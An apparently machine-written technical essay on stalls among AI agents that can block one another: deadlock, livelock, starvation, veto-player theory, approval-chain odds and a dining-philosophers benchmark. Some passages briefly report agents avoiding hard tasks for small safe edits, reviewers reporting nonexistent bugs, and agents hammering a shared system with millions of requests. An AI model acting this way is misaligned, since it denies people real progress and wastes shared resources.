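# Deadlock, livelock and gridlock among AI agents that can block one another

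## What it means for agents to block one another

A deadlock is a state in which each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none of them can move. Operating system designers had a literature on the problem by 1971, and it now occurs among AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that take actions in pursuit of a task. These agents increasingly share code, test machines, markets and approval chains. In many of these arrangements, one agent has a veto over another, meaning it can stop the other by holding something it needs or by refusing consent. Designers often add vetoes for protection, but vetoes can also cause a stall, in which the whole system makes no progress towards its task. Deadlock is the best known kind of stall, but there are others.

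For example, four agents might look after the software of an online shop. The coding agent writes changes, and the test agent tries them on a staging server, a private copy of the live shop. A security reviewer reads each change and can refuse its release, and a release agent puts approved changes on the live site. All four work in one repository, the shared store of the code and its history. Before an agent edits a file, it takes a lock on it, a temporary hold that keeps the others out.

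### Four ways to stall

A coding agent has locked the checkout file and needs the staging server to finish. A test agent has the staging server and needs the checkout file, because one of its tests depends on a line in that file. Each keeps what it has and waits for the other, which is deadlock. *System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, opens with almost the same case, in which one task waits for the disk channel while the task that has the channel waits for the first to finish updating a file.

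Agents can deadlock without competing for files or machines. Suppose the reviewer approves nothing without a test report, the test agent tests only packaged releases, and the release agent packages only what the reviewer has approved. Each rule sounds reasonable, but together they prevent anything from shipping. A lost message can have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) describes a warehouse worker waiting for an instruction that was lost in a communication error.

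The processes of deadlocked agents stay live but produce no commits or error messages, and an agent that is thinking hard looks the same from outside. In a group guessing task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model Qwen3 often recognised that the group was oscillating, could not work out what the others would do, and kept reasoning in circles without stopping. The paper calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". No other agent was withholding anything from the stuck agent, so a search for a cycle of agents waiting on one another would have found nothing.

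In a livelock, the agents keep reacting to one another but get no closer to finishing. Suppose the reviewer adds a check that rejects odd-looking delivery addresses. The coding agent sees that real orders now fail and removes the check. The reviewer notices that the check is missing and puts it back. The many commits can look like progress, and the computing bill grows, but the file keeps returning to an earlier version.

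Language models fall into such cycles quite readily, even when working alone. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, each search C++ contest programs for bugs, apply its own fixes and search again. In each round, the model was given only the current code, without its history. Runs frequently ended with the model adding and removing the same changes indefinitely, and some of those cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. When Gemini made one small edit at a time, starting from correct programs and always choosing its most likely output, a step broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and an agent that reads the repository's history at least has a way to notice that it is repeating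 itself, unlike one that starts every review afresh.

Some livelocks don't repeat. Müller reserves the word "oscillation" for recurring patterns and points out that robots can also dodge one another in endlessly new ways, which a comparison of Monday with Thursday would miss. Extra activity can also undo progress. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced coding agents to keep revising their repairs to 30 short programs. The share of attempts that were correct and had up-to-date test evidence fell from 82% after one revision to 67% after two. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 85%, so some agents found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

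How long a reviewer can block a coding agent depends heavily on the rule for ending the review. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a procedure that approves a change only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and a second agent, the critic, immediately agrees. Otherwise, the coding agent edits the change and the review starts over. This strict rule may be sensible with a good reviewer, but the models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested consistently reported bugs in programs that had none. A reviewer that did the same would block the coding agent indefinitely.

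Starvation is easier to overlook because most of the system works well. The staging server goes to whichever agent has the shortest job, and the coding and test agents always have a short one ready, so the reviewer's hour-long security scan never runs. The daily totals look excellent, and only the age of the oldest unanswered request shows the problem.

The same thing happens when agents use no locks and retry whenever another agent writes first. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating such writes, gives the chance of succeeding within K attempts as 1 − q^K, where q is the probability that each attempt fails, independently of the others. With 16 agents writing to one piece of shared state, q was 0.856. By the formula, the default of five attempts then succeeds about 54% of the time (the paper prints 47%), and reaching 95% takes about 19 attempts. Because real conflicts come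 in bursts, *S-Bus* advises allowing at least twice as many. A limit on retries ends the waiting, but an agent that reaches it gives up and reports an error without having written anything.

Gridlock is a system-wide stall in which many separate blocks keep the existing state in place. For example, the reviewer has refused three releases for three unrelated reasons, the coding agent has forgotten to give back two locks, the staging server is broken, and the release agent is observing a holiday freeze. The agents need not be waiting on one another in a circle. Each block has an explanation, often a good one, and removing any single block would still leave the shop running last month's software.

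The nearest documented case among coding agents comes from the software company Cursor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock on it. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or crashed while holding it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A follow-up from Cursor gives the figure as one to three and adds that more prompting did not help. Some work still got done, so this was severe congestion but not quite gridlock. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard tasks, and Lin reports long periods of churning without progress.

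### The four conditions for deadlock

Coffman and colleagues found that a deadlock arises only when four conditions hold together:

1. Exclusive use: a task claims sole control of the resources it needs.
2. Holding while waiting: a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
3. No forced removal: nobody can take a resource away before its holder has finished with it.
4. Circular waiting: there is a closed chain of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

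Because all four conditions are necessary, removing any one prevents deadlock. In the earlier example, the coding agent holds the checkout file and the test agent holds the staging server. If both could use the server at the same time, the coding agent would run its trial, finish and release the file. If an agent had to release everything it held whenever a request was refused, the coding agent would release the file, and the test agent would take it and finish. If a supervisor could seize the server, the coding agent would finish first and the test agent would start again later. If every agent had to take the file before the server, the second to arrive would hold nothing while it waited for the file, so it would block nobody.

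Each of these has drawbacks. Coffman and colleagues note that exclusive use cannot be dropped for every resource, since two tasks can safely share a file only while neither is changing it, and that seizing a resource may destroy its holder's work. When there is only one resource of each kind and the first three conditions hold, a circle of waiting agents proves there is a deadlock. With three interchangeable staging servers, a circle shows only that deadlock is possible, because an agent outside it may finish and release the third server. This matters to anyone who looks for deadlocks with a wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it waits for. *DPBench* (2026) studies circular wait by testing language-model agents on a version of the dining philosophers, the textbook puzzle about too few forks.

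The four conditions also fit the circle of approvals, if one treats the reviewer's consent as a resource that only the reviewer can hand over. Breaking the third condition removes the deadlock in both cases, but the theory has no term for the difference in consequences. Taking the staging server away from the test agent loses a test run, while taking the decision away from the reviewer means that software goes live without a security check.

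### Safety and liveness

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light. A light that is stuck on red violates liveness, and one that is green in both directions at once violates safety.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) define safety and liveness exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. They prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

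For the shop, "no release goes live without the reviewer's approval" is a safety property, because a single line in the log can show that it failed. "Every finished change eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property, which no log can show to have failed because the decision might still come. Alpern and Schneider accordingly count freedom from deadlock as safety, since a deadlock is a definite bad event, and freedom from starvation as liveness. This suggests that starvation will be harder to establish than deadlock, even though the shop's owner has the same complaint in both cases, that nothing has come out.

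An agent with a veto makes a system safer because it can stop a bad release, but it can also stop a good release or fail to answer. The newsletter Computer Things remarks that, in the extreme case, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A veto need not slow progress much if the reviewer answers within a minute, and it can help progress by stopping a release that would bring the shop down.

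The loss of liveness can be very large, however. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system built around a gateway that rejects any step unless its records, such as the version under review, the task and the test report, match exactly. The system was tested on real software bugs with a limit of 30 minutes per task. An ordinary coding agent produced a correct patch in 14 of 20 cases, a coding agent with an independent reviewer in 11 of 19, and the system with the gateway in 7 of 19. None of the gateway system's runs reached its formal end, so even its seven correct patches never got final acknowledgement. The experimenters cut the study from a planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, the gap between the two reviewed systems could be chance, and a 30-minute limit is hard on any slow procedure. A more serious limitation is that the results give no estimate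 of how often the gateway would have let something wrong through, so any gain in safety is unmeasured.

Caution can keep agents from agreeing even when there is nothing to be cautious about. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers they started with, where no agent had a stake in which number was chosen. With no saboteurs present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the failures came mainly from running out of time rather than settling on a bad number. For the better of the two models, merely mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both were small Qwen3 models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the direction of the effect is probably more durable.

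### Holding, voting no and refusing on principle

The release agent sees the same thing in each of the following cases, which is that the release has not gone out.

The coding agent may have a lock on a file that belongs in the release. This is a veto by holding a resource. The agent often has no opinion about the release, and it may not know that anyone is waiting. In Lin's account, some agents had crashed while holding the lock, so the veto remained after the lock had stopped serving any purpose. Ending such a veto may waste work or leave a file half edited, but it doesn't overrule anyone's judgement.

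Or the reviewer may have read the release and voted no because the new login page lets visitors guess passwords without limit. The reviewer has judged this release worse than leaving things as they are but could approve a different one, so the way forward is to change the login page. Political scientists call such actors veto players and have a large theory about them.

The reviewer may also refuse on principle. It will not pass any release that sends card numbers to an outside company, and waiting, bargaining or sending reminders will not change that. If the task requires sending the card numbers, the stall is the correct outcome, and a designer would be wrong to treat it as a fault to clear. But a reviewer that is merely confused can word its refusal the same way, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

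### What is different about AI agents

Most of this theory was developed for programs that hold a lock for milliseconds and can easily restart. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language-model agent reasons for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds, and that any lock it holds meanwhile blocks everyone else. Agents also read widely, sometimes searching an entire repository, so under strict locking they lock far more than they change; *CoAgent* (2026) concludes that deadlocks become "routine rather than exceptional". Restarting an agent discards minutes of reasoning, and if it has already sent an email or called an outside service, that action may be impossible to undo. The agents are also often copies of one model. In the experiments of *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents that saw the same scene made the same choice, so in a cooking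 game they all went to one station and nobody prepared the ingredients it needed. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared failed debates and found fewer communication failures in teams built on a single model, but more failures to recover from a mistake, which they attribute to shared blind spots. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent may therefore be easy to work with but still approve an error that its veto was meant to stop.

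## Mapping who can block whom

A map of vetoes can start from a list of the things the agents need to do. Beside each action, the designer writes down every agent that could stop it, and how. For the online shop, part of the list would look like this:

| Action | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the checkout file | Whichever agent has locked it | Keeping the lock |
| Try a change on the staging server | Whichever agent is using the server | Keeping the server |
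| Write the test report | Test agent | Not running the tests |
| Approve a release | Security reviewer | Voting no, refusing on principle or failing to answer |
| Put a release on the live site | Release agent | Observing a holiday freeze |

Some vetoes are easy to miss. *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (Knapp, 1987) describes two transactions (units of work on a database) that are both reading the same item. If both then ask to change it, each must wait for the other to let go. AI agents read widely, so an agent that is only reading a file may belong in the table. An agent can also acquire a veto without anyone deciding to give it one. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* notes that parties typically gain a veto over policy when they join a governing coalition. Similarly, an agent that others ask for advice gains a veto as soon as they start waiting for its reply.

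### Drawing the wait-for graph

In a wait-for graph, each agent has an arrow to every agent it is waiting for, and an agent with no outgoing arrow is free to work. If the coding agent has the checkout file, the test agent has the staging server, and each is waiting for what the other has, their two arrows form a cycle.

Suppose the release agent is waiting for the coding agent's finished change. It has an arrow into the cycle, but no arrow leads back to it. It is just as deadlocked as the other two, but Knapp notes that a program that looks for cycles might never report such an agent. People could easily notice this agent's failure rather than the others', because it ships things. Restarting it would not free any of the agents. To find the cause, one has to follow the arrows forward from the agent that seems stuck until they repeat.

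Other arrows come from the rules, so the designer can draw them before any agent runs. The designer can immediately see the circle of approvals among the reviewer, the test agent and the release agent, and since every release needs all three, the first release will deadlock. Locks are harder to judge, because the rules may allow the coding agent to wait for the test agent and the test agent to wait for the coding agent, even if the two waits never happen at the same time. A cycle of possible waits is a warning, and its seriousness depends on how often the agents need the same locks at the same time.

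Pairs of agents are worth checking before longer cycles. Knapp cites theoretical reasons and an empirical study for the claim that over 90% of cycles in typical database applications involve only two parties. This may not carry over to approval chains, where the rules can create long cycles, but it is probably a fair guide for files and servers.

### Cycles and knots

Whether a cycle means deadlock depends on what the waiting agents need. If each agent needs something from *all* of the agents it points to, any cycle is a deadlock, because each agent in it is waiting for the next and none can go first.

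If an agent needs *any one* of several others, a cycle is not enough to prove a deadlock. For example, the shop might add a second staging server. The coding agent has the checkout file and needs either server. The test agent has one server and is waiting for the checkout file, while the release agent is using the other server to rehearse a release. The coding agent and the test agent have arrows to each other, which makes a cycle, but the release agent isn't waiting for anyone. When the rehearsal ends, the coding agent can take the free server, finish its work and give back the file, and then the test agent can continue.

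Now suppose the release agent also needs the checkout file before it can finish rehearsing. All three agents are then waiting, and they form a knot, which is a set of agents in which arrows lead from each one to every other, directly or through others, and no arrow leads out. When each waiting agent needs only one of the agents it points to, a deadlock exists exactly when there is a knot (provided that no message granting a request is already on its way). As with cycles, agents outside the knot can also be deadlocked. The reviewer is one example if it is waiting for either the test agent or the release agent.

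Real requests often mix "all" and "any". A release might need the reviewer's approval and either one of the servers, or approval from any two of three reviewers. Knapp knew of no familiar pattern in the graph that picks out deadlock in these cases. For a small system, however, one can find it by elimination:

1. Mark every agent that is waiting for nobody.
2. Mark any agent that could proceed if all the marked agents finished and handed over what they have.
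3. Repeat step 2 until there is nobody left to add.

Any agent without a mark at the end is deadlocked. In the first example with two servers, the release agent gets a mark immediately, followed by the coding agent and then the test agent. In the second example, no agent gets a mark.

Elimination also handles votes well. Knapp shows that one can always rewrite "any *k* of these *n*" using only "and" and "or", but the result grows exponentially. For example, approval by any 10 of 20 reviewers becomes a choice among 184,756 groups of ten. With elimination, one only has to count the marked reviewers. Voting rules can cause deadlock even without a long chain of waiting. In Knapp's example, two transactions each need a majority of the same locks, and each gets exactly half.

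The procedure assumes that an agent that finishes will hand over what the others need. This is reasonable for a server, but not always for an agent that makes decisions. Suppose the reviewer has read the release and voted no. The reviewer is waiting for nobody, so the procedure marks it, and also marks the release agent that needs its approval. These marks imply that the release will go out, but it never will because the reviewer has rejected it. For decisions, the designer also needs to know what each agent would agree to.

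### What every veto player would accept

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) introduced veto players as a way to compare governments. A veto player is a person or voting body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The alternatives that could defeat the status quo form its "winset". When several players each have a veto, the winset contains only the changes they all prefer to the status quo. If it is empty, no proposal can pass.

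Suppose three of the shop's agents have to agree on how many hours each release must spend on the staging server before it goes live. The coding agent's ideal is 2 hours, the release agent's is 5 and the reviewer's is 9. Between any two options, each agent prefers the one nearer to its ideal.

If the existing rule is 6 hours, the coding agent blocks any increase and the reviewer blocks any cut. The same is true of any existing rule from 2 to 9 hours inclusive, so the rule stays even if nobody would have chosen it.

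If the existing rule is 11 hours, all three agents want it shorter. The coding agent and the release agent would accept anything below 11. The reviewer would accept anything between 7 and 11, because those values are all closer to its ideal of 9 than 11 is. The group can therefore move to any value in that range. Which one it reaches depends partly on the agenda setter, the agent that chooses which proposal goes to the vote. A move to 8 would be the last, since 8 is inside the range where nothing can change, but a move to 10 would leave room for another.

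More generally, let *L* be the lowest ideal point, *H* the highest and *s* the existing state. If *s* is anywhere from *L* to *H*, the group is stuck. If *s* is above *H*, the group can move to anything between 2*H* − *s* and *s*, and if *s* is below *L*, to anything between *s* and 2*L* − *s*. (If failing to agree would lead to something other than the existing state, that fallback outcome takes the place of *s*.)

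These formulas depend only on the two extreme players. If the test agent joins with an ideal of 3 hours and a veto, nothing changes, because it would accept every move from 11 that the other three accept. If a payments agent joins with an ideal of 12, the group cannot leave 11, because the payments agent would accept only rules between 11 and 13 hours and the others want less than 11.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the others "absorb" a player like the test agent. So the distance between agents' ideals matters as well as the number of agents. Twenty agents with ideals between 4 and 6 hours can be stuck only on a rule in that range, while two agents with ideals of 2 and 9 hours can be stuck on any rule between 2 and 9.

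Absorption is easier to get wrong when there is more than one issue. Suppose the agents must also agree on how many checks a release has to pass, and that both issues use a scale from 0 to 10. One player wants (0, 0), another wants (10, 10), and the existing rule is (7, 3). Both would prefer (5, 5). A third player, at (8, 2), is between the other two on each issue separately, but is much closer to the existing rule than to (5, 5). It would block every change the other two could agree on. To be absorbed, a player has to lie on the straight line between two others, or inside the triangle or larger shape that several others form.

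Tsebelis's proof starts with a proposal that all the old players prefer to the existing state and a new player does not. A cut at a right angle through the middle of the line from the existing state to the proposal separates the players nearer the proposal, who prefer it, from the rest. All the old players are on the proposal's side of the cut, and so is every point between them. The new player is not on that side, so it cannot be between them.

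Absorption alone doesn't justify deleting a reviewer. An absorbed player adds no obstacle to change as long as nobody's preferences change and everyone judges proposals correctly. A second security reviewer with exactly the same aims as the first is redundant by this test, but it might catch a vulnerability that the first missed.

### Bodies that vote, and ways round a veto

A body that decides by majority counts as one veto player, and on a single issue it behaves like its middle member. It can be much more flexible than its members would be if each had a veto. With the agents at 2, 5 and 9 again and an existing rule of 9 hours, nothing can change if each agent has a veto. If two votes out of three are enough, the coding agent and the release agent can outvote the reviewer and change the rule to anything between 1 and 9 hours.

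Tsebelis's example is the European Union. Its governments had to agree unanimously, so each had a veto, until the Single European Act of the late 1980s introduced qualified majority voting (which requires more than a simple majority). Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

Replacing vetoes with majority votes could turn a deadlock into a livelock, though. Tsebelis shows that with three players, two issues, and ideal points that do not lie on one line, a majority can defeat any existing state. Whatever rule the agents adopt, two of the three would prefer some other rule, so they could keep replacing it unless something limits how often they can reopen the question.

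Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps, which work for agents with little alteration:

1. List the individuals and bodies whose agreement the rules require.
2. If the same members of a body always form its majority, replace the body with those members. In a parliament of five equal parties, any three can pass a law and no single party has a veto. If three of them form a lasting coalition, each of the three has one.
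3. Remove any player that the others absorb.

The count covers one way of getting something done, and there may be others. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, he refused to sign their government's ordinances. They passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The shop could have the same gap if the reviewer must approve every release but the coding agent can switch on a finished feature by changing a setting. The count is therefore worth repeating for each route to the same result, and any route without veto players deserves particular attention.

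Tsebelis remarks that people want the existing state to be hard to change if they like it and easy to change if they don't, so having more vetoes is neither good nor bad in itself. When a political system cannot change, Tsebelis expects judges and officials to start making the rules themselves, or the government or even the whole regime to fall. Among AI agents, the likely equivalent is an engineer who gets tired of waiting and gives the coding agent permission to release its own work.

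### How well the theory predicts

The theory has some empirical support. In 1999, Tsebelis tested it on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. Others have applied it to subjects including welfare states, inflation and trade agreements.

However, fifteen countries is a small sample, and countries with broad coalitions differ from the rest in many other ways. The 1995 paper raises the same objection to earlier comparisons of Britain with the United States. The prediction is also one-sided, because an empty winset rules out change, while a large one only makes it possible. A government that is free to change policy but doesn't is therefore not evidence against the theory.

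Finding out what the players want is harder. Ganghof (2003) reviews this literature and separates the statistical studies that assume the players' preferences from those that try to measure them. If a researcher assumes that two parties want opposite things, that assumption already contains most of the explanation for a stalemate between them. Explanations given after the event raise the same concern. Tsebelis accounts for the failure of President Clinton's health-care plan by placing the existing system between the positions of the House, the Senate and the president. This is plausible, but one could give a similar explanation for almost any bill that failed.

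Deciding who counts as a veto player is also partly a judgement. Tsebelis's basic method counts presidents, legislative chambers and parties, but leaves out courts, influential ministers and army officers, who have a veto in only some countries.

Other critics doubt the standard view that having more veto players makes a country better able to commit to a policy but slower to adapt. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* questions whether this trade-off is real by looking at how institutions work over time. Players who expect to meet again can exchange a concession this week for one next week, and a map of a single decision won't show that exchange.

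*Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that the models assume a proposal will meet no resistance if it benefits every veto player. This may be their most doubtful assumption for AI agents, since the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to agree even with nothing at stake. A large winset among language-model agents is therefore weaker evidence that the status quo will change than it would be in a parliament.

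Preferences are much easier to measure in agents than in governments. A designer can give each agent the same fifty proposals in private and record which ones it would accept in place of the existing rule. The proposals that all of them accept are the part of the winset that matters in practice, and the designer can find them without assuming that preferences depend on distance from an agent's ideal. Asking again with different wording will show how stable the answers are. If the reviewer's stated ideal changes from 9 hours in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, its position on the line means very little.

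### The odds along a chain of approvals

The test agent with an ideal of 3 hours made no difference because it was certain to say yes whenever the others did. But approvals can also fail by accident, when a reviewer misreads a file or runs out of time, so requiring approval from even an agent with no objections makes success less likely.

Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, a book first published in 1973, studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, which achieved very little although hardly anyone opposed it. They counted seventy separate agreements that the programme needed, and multiplied the odds. If *n* approvals are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% each, ten approvals all succeed 60% of the time, and seventy do so less than 3% of the time. Small differences in *p* matter a great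 deal:

| Chance of each approval | All of 10 succeed | All of 70 succeed | Approvals needed to bring the odds below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 69 |

By this reasoning, it is surprising that any government programme works, as the book's subtitle roughly says. Some do work, so the model must be missing something.

Bowen replied in 1982 that people who want a programme to succeed ask again after a refusal. If every approval gets a second try, independent of the first, the chance of getting each one rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all seventy rises to about 84%. This adds little work, because on average only three or four of the seventy need the second try.

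Bowen also suggested bundling the approvals. If the seventy approvals are grouped into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the overall chance rises to about 60%, although one objection may then block a whole package. Early approvals can also make later ones more likely. If the first ten succeed at 95% each and this raises the remaining sixty to 99%, the overall chance is about 33%, compared with under 3% if all seventy stay at 95%. Organisers can also cut the programme so that it needs fewer approvals.

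Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reexamined the argument and concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. This seems right, so the 3% figure is unsuitable as a forecast. Designers of AI agents can still use the arithmetic by replacing the invented 95% with a rate from their logs.

The bigger difficulty is the assumption of independence, which can fail in several ways. A second try helps only if the first failure was an accident. Suppose that one refusal in five is firm, so that 1% of approvals will never come. Two tries each then get all seventy approvals only 44% of the time, and unlimited tries would raise that only to 49%. A forecast that treats firm refusals as accidents is therefore much too high.

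Approvals can also depend on one another. With ten approvals at 95% each, the chance that a release gets all ten could be as high as 95%, if the refusals always fall on the same releases, or as low as 50%, if they never do. Reviewers built on the same model will probably be nearer the top of that range. That helps releases get out, but ten such reviewers may offer little more protection than one. Reviewers with opposing goals lower the chance. If every extra check that the security reviewer favors makes the site slower, an agent responsible for speed is more likely to refuse the releases that the security reviewer approves.

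Retrying a review can correct a mistaken refusal of a good release, but it also gives a bad release another chance to be approved by mistake. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of approving a particular bad release on each reading, and the coding agent submits that release five times, the chance of at least one approval is about 23%. Allowing retries after a timeout or a crash is much safer than allowing them after a reasoned refusal, unless the release has changed in the meantime.

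### Resources that nobody uses

Every method so far depends on somebody asking for something. A resource can have so many vetoes over it that nobody bothers to ask.

Heller (1998) calls this an anticommons, a resource that people use too little because many owners each have the right to keep others out. In a commons, such as an open fishery, nobody has that right, so people tend to use too much. Heller's example is Moscow after the fall of communism, where shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement in front of them were full of goods. Several owners, including different levels of government, had rights over the same shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree.

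Other factors may explain the kiosks better than vetoes do. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, points out that a kiosk costs much less to set up than a shop, which matters when credit is scarce. Taxes, corruption and organised crime also gave traders reasons to stay small. The Moscow case is therefore weak evidence that vetoes alone kept the shops empty, but the logic of the anticommons does not depend on it.

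The online shop might keep a store of past customer orders that would be excellent for testing. After various incidents, five agents have each gained the power to refuse access to it. If each independently approves 80% of requests, a request succeeds about 33% of the time. The coding agent can make up ten orders in a few seconds, so it does that instead of requesting access, and its tests miss the odd addresses that real customers type in. The wait-for graph has no arrow for this because no agent is waiting, and there is no rejected proposal to examine.

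To find such cases, the designer can make a second list, organized by resource, that shows how many agents can refuse access to each resource and how often it is used. If a resource has many vetoes and little use, the designer has reason to look more closely, though sometimes the resource is just not very useful. For customers' personal data, the vetoes may have been meant to prevent use. Heller warns that gathering scattered rights back into a usable bundle can be slow and brutal. Editing AI agents' permissions, however, may take only a few minutes, so a veto can easily be removed before anyone has found out why it was there.

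## Preventing deadlock over shared resources

A designer can rule out deadlock over files, servers and other lockable resources before any agent starts work by making one of the four Coffman conditions impossible: exclusive use, holding while waiting, no forced removal, or circular waiting. The basic methods date from the 1960s, and each works if every agent follows it. But some of them are much more wasteful with language-model agents, because they are slow and often discover what they need only partway through a task.

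### Taking resources in a fixed order

The designer can prevent circular waiting by numbering the resources and making every agent take them in ascending order. In the online shop, the checkout file might be number 1 and the staging server number 2. An agent that holds the server may not request the file. If it later needs the file, it must release the server, take the file and queue for the server again.

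Temple University's *CIS 307*, a page of course notes, puts the rule this way: a process that holds resource number *h* may not request resource number *k* if *k* < *h*. To see why this prevents deadlock, suppose that *n* agents are waiting in a circle, so that agent 1 waits for agent 2, agent 2 waits for agent 3, and so on until agent *n* waits for agent 1. Let *r*₁ be the number of the resource that agent 1 wants, *r*₂ the number of the one that agent 2 wants, and so on. Agent 2 has resource *r*₁ and is asking for *r*₂, so the rule implies that *r*₁ < *r*₂. Repeating this step round the circle gives

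*r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₙ < *r*₁

No number is less than itself, so the circle cannot exist.

The proof assumes that no agent asks for something it already has. This assumption fails when two agents reading the same file both ask to change it, as in Knapp's example. Numbering doesn't help because there is only one resource, so an agent that might change a file has to take the exclusive lock at the start. Similarly, if the shop has several identical servers, they share one number, and an agent that needs two must ask for both together.

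An agent also has to follow the order for as long as it holds any resource, which is easy to get wrong. *Avoiding deadlock in multitasking systems*, a 1968 paper by Havender, describes the part of IBM's OS/360 operating system that gathered resources for each step of a job. An earlier design took devices first and memory second, but the routine that chose devices for a job's second step ran in memory left over from the first. The job therefore held memory while it asked for devices, which broke the order. The final design took data files first, then memory, then devices. An AI agent that keeps the staging server between tasks would make the same mistake if its next task began by locking a file.

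Coffman and colleagues note that a rule about the order of resource requests can be built into the system or left as a convention for programs to follow. OS/360 enforced its rule only when starting jobs, so running programs could still deadlock by making further requests. For language-model agents, a convention is usually a paragraph in the prompt, which Yang and colleagues regard as a limited and brittle guarantee. A lock manager that rejects out-of-order requests is safer because it works even when an agent doesn't follow the rule.

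### Identical agents round a table

*DPBench*, a benchmark by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tests whether language-model agents can avoid deadlock without being given a rule. Five agents play philosophers at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. On each turn it can take the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. After eating, it automatically returns both forks and is hungry again.

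In the simultaneous version, all five choose before seeing what the others do. In the sequential version, they move one at a time and each sees the result of earlier moves. The table gives the share of episodes that *DPBench* counts as deadlocked, when the agents cannot send messages:

| Player | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
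| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When everyone moved at once, random play deadlocked less often than any of the models. With only 20 or 30 episodes for each player, the gap between random play and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but the other four models were clearly worse. Random play still isn't a good strategy, because it produced only 0.30 meals per turn for the whole table, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2.

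Random players do well at avoiding deadlock because they rarely all do the same thing. At this table, deadlock requires every philosopher to hold the fork on the same side. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to reason alike and so reach for the same side. In one episode with three GPT-5.2 philosophers, all of them took their right fork, and two said they were following "a consistent order".

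The agents had half remembered the right solution. They shared a rule of taking the right fork first, but each agent's right fork is its neighbour's left fork, so the rule doesn't put the forks in a fixed order. If they had numbered the forks and each taken the lower-numbered one first, one agent would have started on the opposite side from the others, and they could not have ended up waiting on one another in a circle.

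The same tendency appears in less artificial tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They resorted to programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

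Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and makers. The shop's four agents have different roles, which should also help. Ten coding agents with the same model and prompt would be much more like the dining philosophers.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several ways to stop Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, from getting stuck in the simultaneous version:

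| Change | Deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five turns | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| An ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |

The ordering rule required even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first. Neighbours with different parity then start on different sides, which prevents a circular wait. This rule produced the most meals and needed only a different prompt, although the philosophers shared meals less evenly than they did with three rounds of messages.

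With one round of messages, agents can announce plans but can't revise them in response to one another. In earlier tests with other models, messages also arrived a turn late, and agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. Three rounds let agents settle on different roles before anyone moves, but require four to five times as many model calls.

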